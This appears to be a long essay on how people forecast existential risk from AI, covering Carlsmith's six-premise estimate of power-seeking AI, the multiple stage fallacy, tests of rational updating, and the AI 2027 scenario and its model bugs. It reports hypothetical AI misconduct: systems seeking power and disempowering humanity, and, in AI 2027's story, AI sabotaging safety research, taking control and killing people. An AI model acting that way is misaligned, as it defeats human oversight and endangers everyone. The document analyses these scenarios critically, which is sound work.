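| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
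| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The guests therefore disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and less than expected about current facts or values. Debates about jobs were similar, and nearly half of their root disagreements were about forecasts. Values seemed to matter more in debates about AI companions, where guests disputed whether a relationship with a machine could be as good as one with a person. However, there were too few arguments on that subject for a firm conclusion.

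Koçak and colleagues think their result supports Rosenberg and colleagues' finding, since both projects traced the dispute about extinction mostly to different expectations rather than different morals. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is some evidence for this conclusion. But podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and the percentages depend on how language models classified the disagreements. The models also compared people who had never spoken to each other, and some of the contradictions might have disappeared if they had talked.

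Pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue at greater length. Extra premises don't always weaken an argument, because they can provide a separate route to the conclusion. LeCun's argument had three such routes, while Yampolskiy's was a single chain.

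Koçak and colleagues don't say why guests argue as they do, and their method couldn't detect a motive. A motive could easily influence guests' forecasts and claims about causes, because listeners can't look these up as they can a current fact.

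## Carlsmith's estimate of risk from power-seeking AI

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, divided an argument about AI risk into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), gave each a probability and multiplied them. Readers could see how confident he was in each premise, which people usually can't tell when they hear a guest make a similar argument on a podcast. Critics could also find the exact premise they disagreed with. Some of them argued that dividing a prediction into steps makes it look less likely than it is. If so, anyone who wanted to dismiss a risk could easily do it by dividing the prediction into steps.

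### Six premises and one number

Carlsmith examined the possibility that people will build AI systems that seek power over humans, and will permanently lose control of them. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans that accurately account for what power over people would let them do. He chose 2070 as his deadline so that many readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether the claims were true.

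| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems is possible and affordable. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
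| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation is

$$P(\text{all six}) = P(1) \times P(2 \mid 1) \times P(3 \mid 1,2) \times \dots \times P(6 \mid 1,\dots,5)$$

where the vertical bar means "if". These conditions make a large difference. Carlsmith gave premise 4 a 65% chance because, if premises 2 and 3 hold, developers are already tempted to use systems that would seek power. If he had estimated premise 4 without assuming anything, his doubts about the first three premises would have lowered that figure too, and the multiplication would have counted those doubts twice.

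In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. The report still shows the original figures for the six premises, so a reader can't tell which ones he changed his mind about. Small changes would have been enough, since raising each of the first five figures by about 15% of its value (from 65% to 75%, for example, or from 40% to 46%) doubles the total. Few readers would call either 60% or 80% unreasonable for a step they know little about, but six steps at 60% each give a total of about 5%, and six at 80% give about 26%.

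Carlsmith acknowledged that his estimate was unstable. When he put in low and high estimates for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also noted that he most often discussed AI risk with friends and colleagues who worried about it, and he expected this selection effect to influence his thinking in ways unrelated to the truth. He tried to adjust for that, and for his sense that visions of the future this specific usually turn out wrong, but he didn't say how much either adjustment changed his numbers.

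### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy invited outsiders to review a draft of Carlsmith's report. Twelve published their reviews, and their overall risk estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares. Half of the twelve put the risk at 2% or less. Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to collect estimates from superforecasters, and Carlsmith discussed the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

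The table compares Carlsmith's original figures with the superforecasters' medians and the figures of two reviewers, Thorstad and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress.

| Premise | Thorstad | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 75% | 80% | 65% | 77% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 20% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 0.1% | 58% | 40% | 75% |
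| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 30% | 25% | 65% | 90% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 0.5% | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 98% | 40% | 95% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 0.00002% | 0.2% | 5% | 44% |
| Stated overall estimate | 0.00002% | 1% | 5% | 65% |

All four columns give similar probabilities that people will be able to build such systems. Most of the difference between Thorstad and Kokotajlo comes from premises 3 and 5. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, and their figures imply about a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage, not far below his 14%. They disagreed with him mainly about whether people could contain the damage, so arguing about how soon powerful AI will arrive would do little to settle this dispute.

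The superforecasters also gave premise 6 a probability of only 40%. Carlsmith was disinclined to defer to them on this premise because he thought it was largely a question of ethics. For instance, someone who expects the AI systems to create a good future may not regard humanity's loss of power as a catastrophe.

### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each one, so Trump's chance of winning the nomination was at most 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance at 75%.

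Eliezer Yudkowsky made this his leading example of what he called the multiple stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online encyclopaedia article that quotes him, describes several ways in which multiplying the probabilities of stages can produce too low a figure. When estimating each stage, people may forget to assume that the earlier ones have happened, and even if they remember, they find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned by then. They may also overlook routes to the same outcome that skip a stage on the list. And because people tend to avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, a longer list usually gives a lower product, so a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more stages.

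Trump's nomination doesn't prove that Silver's 2% estimate was unreasonable, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The mismatch in March is better evidence of a mistake, because Silver's method required him to estimate Trump's chance of passing the last two stages if he had passed the first four. If he had given the last two stages a combined probability of 75% and kept the other four at 50%, his original estimate would have been about 5%, three times the 1.6% that six stages at 50% produce.

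Yudkowsky concluded that people shouldn't use the method at all. His other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that each of his probabilities did assume success at the earlier steps, and that he knew of no other plausible route to revival. He conceded that it is hard to imagine being in a future where several surprising things have already happened, and that his first version had so many categories for "other" failures that they added up to 75%.

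Kaufman wanted cryonics to work, and he chose the probability at which he would sign up before building his model, so his low figure probably didn't come from a wish to dismiss the idea. He also pointed out that businesses routinely break down the path from first contact to sale into steps, and that these estimates do fairly well. This success may not carry over to Carlsmith's problem, because businesses can count how many customers complete each step, and there is no similar count of how often AI systems that cause a trillion dollars of damage go on to disempower humanity.

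Carlsmith knew of the objection when he wrote his report. He replied that stating an argument in very few premises can hide how many things it requires, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. He agreed that his six premises left out some routes to disaster. For example, developers might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

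Carlsmith also rewrote the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. The agreement is only weak evidence that the number of steps hadn't distorted his answer, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep the versions consistent.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave the same three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even that was too low, partly because he might have committed the multiple stage fallacy himself. But he and Carlsmith multiplied the same number of steps, so the gap between 5% and 77% must come mostly from their beliefs about AI.

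In the last two rows of the table, the superforecasters' overall estimate is five times the product of their medians, and Kokotajlo's is 1.5 times his product. The fallacy is one possible explanation for these gaps. Kokotajlo did worry about it, but he could also have been allowing for routes outside the six premises. The superforecasters' gap could come from using medians, even if no forecaster made a mistake. Suppose one forecaster gives 10% to both steps of an argument, a second gives 10% and 90%, and a third gives 90% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. But two of the three forecasters put the total at 9%, so the median total is 9%.

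### Does disaster or survival need more luck?

Carlsmith's premises make catastrophe depend on several things going wrong, whereas Soares (2022) argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* that humanity survives only if several things go right. He thinks researchers have to work out how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, the organisations that build the systems have to manage them safely, and somebody has to find a way of using them that prevents global destruction. He calls ruin "disjunctive" because failure at any one of these would be enough to cause it. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

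If survival needs six things and each has a 60% chance, multiplying those chances as before gives humanity about a 5% chance of surviving.

The objections to Carlsmith's method apply here too. A world that has solved the technical problem probably has more competent institutions, so the chance of safe management should be higher given a technical solution. If the six things were independent, the chance of survival would be 5%, but if one underlying cause made them all succeed or fail together, it would be 60%. The list may also omit some routes to survival. Carlsmith thought that early failures might lead to recalls, laws and even international bans, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. He doubted that such responses would be reliable, but they would give humanity more than one chance.

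Whichever structure an analyst uses, she has to estimate how closely the steps are connected and how many ways the outcome could happen without each one.

### How a motivated analyst could use either structure

An analyst who wants to dismiss a risk can list many steps on the way to disaster, give each a moderate probability, and leave out other routes to disaster. One who wants to raise the alarm can do the same with the conditions for survival. Both can use probabilities that look reasonable and present the result as careful work. Arbital warns that the dismissive version may be especially persuasive to readers who have learned about the conjunction fallacy.

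Suppose Ana accepts a list of six steps to catastrophe at 60% each, and later accepts a list of six conditions for survival at 60% each. Multiplying the probabilities in each list gives about 5% for catastrophe and 5% for survival. Since one or the other must happen, 90% of the probability is missing. At least one list must contain steps that aren't necessary or probabilities that don't properly assume that the earlier steps happened.

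Another check is to merge two adjacent steps and ask the analyst for the probability of both happening as a single event. If she gave each step 50%, she should answer 25%. If she says 40%, dividing the event into steps has lowered her total. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters a similar question: whether the product of their six probabilities differed from the figure they would have given directly, and in which direction.

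These comparisons are more informative if a different person makes each version, since one person can adjust the numbers until they match. An opponent could also draw up the list of steps, or add routes the analyst left out. If this changes the total greatly, readers shouldn't put much trust in either figure. They still won't know whether the original analyst had a motive, because an honest person can also choose a misleading list.

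### Foreseeing one's own change of mind

Carlsmith's estimate doubled in about a year. In a later essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) asks how worried we will feel when we can see advanced machine intelligence up close, and argues that if we can predict such a change, we should worry accordingly now.

The reason is that the weighted average of a person's possible future probabilities has to equal her present one. The same rule limited how far the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project could expect any crux to move them. It holds because every future that contains a catastrophe also contains one of the possible pieces of evidence, so adding up the catastrophes across all the evidence she might see must give the total she started with.

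Suppose Ana now gives catastrophe a 10% chance. She imagines watching an AI system run a laboratory by itself, and thinks there's a 70% chance that she will then put the risk at 30%, and a 30% chance that she will put it at 5%. Her expected future estimate is 22.5%. If she trusts that future judgment, she has no reason to wait and should already put the risk at 22.5%.

She could instead decide that her future self will overreact. The rule assumes that she will weigh the evidence correctly, but an impressive machine might frighten her for the same reasons that an absorbing story does. To decide between these explanations, she can ask what she would learn in the laboratory. If she is already almost certain that such systems are coming, she would learn little from seeing one, so a jump to 30% would mean that either her present calm or her future alarm is mistaken. Carlsmith has come to put less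 weight on his gut feelings, which were comparatively sceptical of disaster. But the rule also works in the other direction, so someone who expects her alarm to fade once the excitement about a new product has passed should be less alarmed today.

Carlsmith calls it a misconception that, under this rule, people should never be able to predict the direction in which they will change their minds. His discussion of the superforecasters' forecasts gives an example. He thought they would probably come to lower numbers than his. He also thought he would have become more worried if they hadn't, so he reasoned that he had to become at least somewhat less worried when they did.

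To put invented numbers on this, suppose he started at 10% and saw an 80% chance that their figure would be lower than his. If he would have gone up to 14% on finding that it wasn't lower, he has to go down to 9% on finding that it was:

$$0.2 \times 14\% + 0.8 \times 9\% = 10\%$$

Carlsmith could predict with 80% confidence that his estimate would fall slightly, but the average change was zero because there was also a small chance of a large rise. He did become somewhat more sceptical of his own view. He gave several reasons for not moving further, including that he found the superforecasters' written arguments unpersuasive and already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

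### Testing a record of changing forecasts

A coherent forecaster's expected change in probability is zero, so economists can look for errors in a series of forecasts without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) compare movement with the reduction in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability. Uncertainty is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is that probability, and it is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Someone who often changes her mind for good reasons should, on average, be getting closer to an answer, so over many forecasts her movement should equal the reduction in her uncertainty.

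The proof is short. If a forecast changes from $p$ to $q$, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

$$(q-p)^2 - \big[\,p(1-p) - q(1-q)\,\big] = (2p-1)(p-q)$$

When the forecaster holds $p$, the expected value of $q$ is $p$, so the right-hand side has an expected value of zero, however informative the evidence is.

The test is attractive for speculative risks because it can be applied to questions that nobody has answered yet. Suppose a researcher's published estimates of the probability of a catastrophe are 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. Movement is the sum of the squared changes, which is 4 × 0.3², or 0.36. Her uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, at both the start and the end, so it has not fallen.

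An honest researcher could still have produced this series. If she is at 20% and awaits news that will either raise her to 50% or rule out the catastrophe, she should expect the first kind of news 40% of the time. If she is at 50% and awaits news that will either lower her to 20% or make the catastrophe certain, she should expect the first kind 62.5% of the time. She could therefore go through the whole series without error about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.625 × 0.4 × 0.625). About three in fifty such researchers might do so, and a critic who picked them out afterwards would be misled by a selection effect. The simplest of Augenblick and Rabin's bounds, which is deliberately cautious, requires a single series starting at 0.2 to have total movement of 3.2 before anyone can reject honest updating at the usual 5% level, almost nine times the movement here.

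Pooling many forecasts gives a much stronger test. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' movement was 20% greater than the reduction in their uncertainty. Those who moved too much on one event also tended to do so on others, which suggests a lasting habit.

Excess movement shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify a motive. A forecaster may overreact to news or forget how much evidence supported her earlier estimate. Random noise in her answers also adds movement, though Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the noise would have to be implausibly large to explain the 20%. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, in an experiment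 and in betting and financial markets. Most news about speculative risks is weak evidence, so researchers might change their minds too much even if they had no preferred answer.

A single motive can also produce opposite results in the test. Ben, who graded reassuring news too harshly, drifted upwards from 10%. While he is below 50%, the drift makes him more uncertain, so he shows too much movement. If he continues past 50%, the same bias makes him look too certain for how little he has moved. Clara, who graded alarming news too harshly, drifted down from 10% and shows too little movement from the start. An honest person whose first estimate was too high, and who corrects it as evidence comes in, also shows too little movement.

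Augenblick and Rabin note that a different test would probably be better at finding motivated beliefs if the investigator knows which belief the person favours. The simplest version would check whether Ben's estimates rise on average over many questions he would like answered yes. Brown and Chan (2025) show the difference between the two kinds of evidence in *How Much Can I Make?*, a study of what Americans expected to earn. They found movement of 518% of the reduction in uncertainty, which they think measurement error alone is unlikely to explain, but this figure doesn't show whether wishes affected people's expectations. Separately, they found that people changed their expectations more after wage offers that were higher than expected, which is at least consistent with wishful thinking.

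The test is also harder to use on people who think a risk is tiny. Augenblick and Rabin suggest collecting forecasts with a total movement of at least 3 before relying on the pooled test. A worried forecaster whose estimate changes by 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to that total each time, so 300 such changes would be enough. A sceptic whose estimate moves between 0.1% and 0.2% adds one millionth each time and would need three million changes. An investigator could therefore detect that worried forecasters change their minds too much long before she could detect the same in sceptics, even if the sceptics doubled or halved their estimates every week.

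## AI 2027: a story joined to a forecasting model

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher whose own estimate of the risk Carlsmith assessed was 65%. Carlsmith gave six probabilities and very little narrative, while *AI 2027* tells a story, in places month by month, of how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027 and what might follow. Its five research supplements cover computing power, AI timelines, the speed of later progress, the goals AI systems might have, and security.

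Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, by the group's count. Many of them thought the story was the output of the forecasting models in the supplements, which was only partly true.

### One story with two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that trains AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2027 these systems have almost automated coding, and China steals one of them. Each system helps build a better one, and within about a year the systems far surpass the best humans at every mental task. OpenBrain's staff see signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research. After someone leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

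In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and its AI systems design successors that share their goals instead of humanity's. By 2030 the AIs control almost everything and kill nearly all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few extra months to switch to a safer design, and the new design works.

Eli Lifland, one of the writers, explained on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, why the story has two endings (*50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). The team wanted to show what success might look like, and worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They also tried to write a hopeful ending in which people had much longer to make AI safe, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic. Lifland considers that failure informative, and it may be. But people who have spent a year working out how a race would unfold may also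 find other futures harder to imagine, much as the mechanics with the shorter fault tree overlooked the missing branches.

### Why 2027

When the project began in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median date for human-level AI was 2027, meaning he thought it as likely as not to arrive by that year. His median had moved later by the time of publication. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the team left it in 2027. In the website's first footnote, quoted in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the writers said that their medians were somewhat later and that the scenario showed "something like our mode". In November 2025 the team added a more prominent note to prevent misunderstandings.

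A mode is the single most likely value, but it can still be quite unlikely. Suppose Ana gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, and 45% later or never. Her mode is 2027, but she gives it only a 28% chance of arriving by the end of that year, and her median is 2029. A reader who remembers only the title could easily mistake the mode for the median. This could happen without anyone having a motive, because the date stayed in the story for a practical reason. A detailed plot takes a lot of work to rewrite, whereas a probability can be changed in a few seconds.

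Lifland also said that many of the details were unlikely. For example, the team forced itself to choose specific goals for the AI systems, and he recalled giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. As the forecasters in Istanbul showed, readers can easily forget that such details make a story less probable.

However, choosing the most likely event at every step can make a scenario too uneventful. Lifland imagined a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. The chance of at least one such event in two years is then 52%, but a writer who always picks the more likely option will never include one. The team therefore tried not to make the story too normal, and Lifland thought afterwards that they might have included too few surprises. This is a legitimate reason to include dramatic events, but a writer can't use it to check whether a particular event is there for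 realism or for entertainment.

Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts of AI 2027 to make them more engaging. He also introduced the project on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Introducing AI 2027*. The project's website credits him with "the fun parts of the story", and Lifland considers him a very large contributor to its success.

### How the models shaped the story

The supplements influenced the story to different degrees. The team forecast computing power early and put the results straight into the scenario. It also listed several hypotheses about what goals AI systems might have, then used the one that seemed most likely. The model of later progress helped set the time between milestones, such as automated coding and fully automated research.

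The timelines model, which produced the graphs that critics later attacked, had much less influence. The team chose 2027 before finishing the model, based on Kokotajlo's judgement and a cruder early version, and then used the finished model mainly to explain and check that choice. Kokotajlo said they would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. A team member estimated that the model had received about 5% as much work as the scenario.

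One participant in the online debate reported that most people he spoke to outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn this. Kokotajlo objected that it would be false to say the models played no meaningful part. Both can be right, because a model can influence a story without generating it. If the trend in the data had produced the date, the date would be evidence independent of the writers' beliefs. But if the writers chose the date and then found a curve that passed through it, readers have learned mainly what some experienced forecasters believe.

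Lifland conceded that the timelines supplement didn't prominently warn readers how much it relied on the forecasters' guesses. He hesitated to add a warning because he thought it might lead people to dismiss a forecast he considered informative. He acknowledged that this hesitation might be motivated reasoning in favour of what he had already published.

### A growth curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a long critique of the timelines supplement and its code. The supplement forecasts when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends a trend in METR's measurements of "time horizons". An AI system has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take skilled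 humans an hour.

The forecasters started with a horizon of 15 minutes and a median doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave about 45% probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

The table shows how the horizon grows on the way there, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

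| Doublings | Months since the start | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 29 | 256 hours |
| 20 | 40 | 131 working years |
| 30 | 43 | 134,000 working years |

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, and the formula gives no meaningful answer for later dates. These figures leave out a separate part of the model, in which AI speeds up research and brings the predicted dates forward. Titotal asked what could make the horizon grow so fast. Near the end of the curve, the length of the tasks AI systems can do grows tenfold within weeks, although a company's computers, data and staff would hardly change in that time.

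*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025) defends the infinity. METR defines the length of a task by how long humans take, so an AI system better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If people can build such a system with finite computing power, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Lifland added that long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so a system that has learned to manage a one-year project may need to learn little more to manage a two-year one.

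These are reasons to expect the curve to bend eventually, but they don't show that it was already bending in 2025 or that each doubling should take 10% less time. Lifland estimated the difficulty of successive doublings from his own coding experience, without checking what his answers implied, and found that the formula was too aggressive for short tasks. The team kept the formula because they found no better one that was as simple. They also said they should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% probability.

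### Starting from fifteen nanoseconds

The 45 months depend only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction, not on the starting horizon. An AI system that could do only 15-nanosecond tasks would therefore also reach an infinite horizon in 45 months. It would take 44 months and about 36 doublings to get to 15 minutes, then cover the rest in the last month. When a reader started the full simulation at 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035 because the simulation also included runs with slower kinds of growth.

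The *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the starting doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI systems become more capable, a much weaker system should start with a much longer doubling time. A system that began at 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling in order to have a doubling time of 4.5 months when it reached 15 minutes. This answers the objection for anyone who already accepts that growth is superexponential, but it also means that the result depends heavily on how fast horizons were doubling in early 2025, which is hard to measure.

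The result is just as sensitive to the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon would reach infinity after 90 months if the figure were 5%, and after 22.5 months if it were 20%. The original simulation treated the 10% as certain. Lifland later allowed it to vary, and the team's next model used a median of 8%, which would lengthen the wait from 45 months to 56.

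### Many guesses and a bug

METR's trend then consisted of 11 data points, but titotal counted nine adjustable parameters in the simpler method and about five more in the complex one. To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted them with two curves that had three adjustable parameters each. Both fitted the past about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The team agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

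Titotal also found mismatches between the published text and the code. The team had shared a graph of superexponential growth that the model hadn't produced, and Alexander had called it AI 2027's prediction. The graph's caption said each doubling got 15% easier, while the code used 10%. Lifland agreed that the graph did not represent typical runs of the model.

The supplement's more complex method began with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. But the simulation used dates that the forecasters had estimated themselves, partly with the curve in mind, instead of the curve itself. Titotal first wrote that the supplement did not disclose those dates, then found them in one of its tables and apologised, but still thought the text gave the wrong impression.

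The most consequential mistake was in how the code calculated the speed-up from AI assistance. The forecasters estimated that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and would make it 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders existed. For the halfway point, the code multiplied these numbers and took the square root, which gives 3.06. Lifland had meant to do this only with the improvement over unaided research, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1:

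$$\sqrt{1.1 \times 8.5} \approx 3.06 \qquad\qquad 1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} \approx 1.87$$

The bug therefore greatly exaggerated how much AI would help researchers along the way. Titotal noticed the problem by running the model backwards to 2022, where it gave a research speed of about 0.6 times the speed without AI, as if AI had slowed research down. Anyone can run this kind of check on a model of an unprecedented event, because it needs only data about the past.

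The team paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing the bug alone moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder nine months later. All the corrections to the simpler method together moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. A superhuman coder in 2027 was still plausible, but the original date had seemed more precise than it was. The supplement had already given readers a reason for caution, because FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote it, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected.

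### Is a flawed model better than none?

Titotal objected to presenting a rough model as rigorous research, attaching it to a gripping story, and promoting the result to people who then made important decisions based on it. Titotal did not object to rough models or science fiction in themselves. Titotal advised people to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

The team replied that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which takes several years and brings benefits over a whole career. She could ignore human-level AI because it is too speculative, which in effect assumes that it is far away, or she could avoid every major commitment because the future is uncertain, which means acting as if it might be near. Estimating a 10% chance that it arrives before she graduates at least lets her weigh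 the two possibilities.

One critic responded by citing the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake America's, and a paper on government debt that helped justify austerity before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. In such cases a formal model may do more harm than an ordinary guess, because people trust it more.

The disagreement is largely about how much weight readers will give the model. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. If she gives the original model's 55% a quarter of the weight and her own estimate the rest, she moves to 21%. When corrections later lower the model's figure to 30%, she moves back to 15%. If she had adopted the model's figure outright, she would have gone from 55% to 30%. The flawed model did Ana little harm in the first case, and publishing the code let critics find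 the flaws. But she would need to know that the model rests largely on guesses to discount it this way, and many readers of *AI 2027* had not understood that.

### How events have compared so far

The team deliberately filled the story with checkable predictions. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded those for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that progress on quantitative measures ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 the team revised this to about 75%, and a judgement in August put it at 70–90%.

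At 65% of the predicted pace, a year of progress in the story takes about 18 months. The story's AI systems surpass humans at everything at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. If the 65% pace continued, they would do so around the middle of 2029. At 75%, they would do so around the end of 2028. These dates are rough because the scenario depends on progress speeding up.

Scores also varied widely between the measures that make up the average. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that the combined score for company revenue and valuation was 80%, with revenue ahead of the prediction. The score for how much AI speeds up research was only 17%, mostly because the graders had revised their starting point. They lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025 after METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. AI Futures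 Project suggests that this revision may have made the grade unfairly harsh.

The team was therefore grading its own work, and it had to choose which measures to include, how to weight them, and what to do when the starting point changed. A group with a reputation to protect might make these choices generously. There is some evidence that this team didn't, because an outside review was kinder. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* judged that progress was only about a month behind the story. But that review covered predictions for mid-2025, such as that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. Many people who expected much slower progress would have predicted the same, so the accuracy of these predictions is weak evidence about who was correct.

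A better test would be to compare the team with other forecasters who answered the same questions in advance. AI Digest ran such a survey for 2025, and the research institute Epoch AI analysed the answers in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Epoch wrote the analysis with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, so it is not fully independent either.

### Forecasts that moved both ways

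The team's timelines grew longer, then shorter. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. About three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median to mid-2028, partly because METR had revised its time horizons, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again, and somewhat more confidence in them.

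Such a series is easy to misread because a change in the headline date may come from a change in what is being forecast. An automated coder differs from the original model's superhuman coder, and both differ from AI that matches humans at everything. In January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news reports about the revisions contained substantial errors.

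Forecasters who wanted human-level AI to be near would be slow to lengthen their timelines and quick to shorten them. Kokotajlo and Lifland lengthened theirs after criticism and shortened them after new measurements, as one would expect from honest updating. But a handful of revisions can't rule out a bias, because Augenblick and Rabin's test can detect one only when forecasts move far more than these have.

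### Persuasive, sound, accurate or likely

*AI 2027* raises four separate questions: whether the story was persuasive, whether the model was sound, whether the near-term predictions were accurate, and whether the catastrophic ending is likely. Admirers can point to how much of 2025 it got right, and critics can point to the bug, but neither fact answers all four.

The number of visitors shows that the story reached people, but nobody measured their beliefs before and after, so we don't know whether it changed their minds. Even if it did, that would not be evidence for or against its dates, because Alexander could presumably have written an equally engaging story about 2040.

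The flaws in the model remove one reason to believe that superhuman AI will arrive in 2027, but they don't show that it won't, since Kokotajlo had other reasons for choosing that year. Even a model without bugs could still be badly wrong if its growth curve had the wrong shape.

Accurate predictions for 2025 are also little evidence about that shape. If the horizon starts at the supplement's 15 minutes, with a doubling time of 4.5 months and no speed-up from AI, then after nine months, at about the end of 2025, it reaches 60 minutes under exponential growth and 65 under superexponential growth. METR's measurements are far too noisy to distinguish these. After three years, the horizon is 64 hours under exponential growth and about five working years under superexponential growth. *AI 2027* warns that its forecasts become much more uncertain after 2026, when the effects of AI on AI research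 begin to dominate. Accurate predictions for 2025 therefore support the least controversial part of the forecast.

The catastrophic ending needs further assumptions about what AI systems will want and how people will respond. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 40% chance of superhuman AI by 2030, and a 10% chance that it would kill nearly everyone if it arrived. The combined probability is 4%. If rapid progress raises her 40% to 80%, the combined probability doubles to 8%, even though she has learned nothing about how likely such an AI would be to kill nearly everyone. Most of the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project disputed the second number rather than the first.

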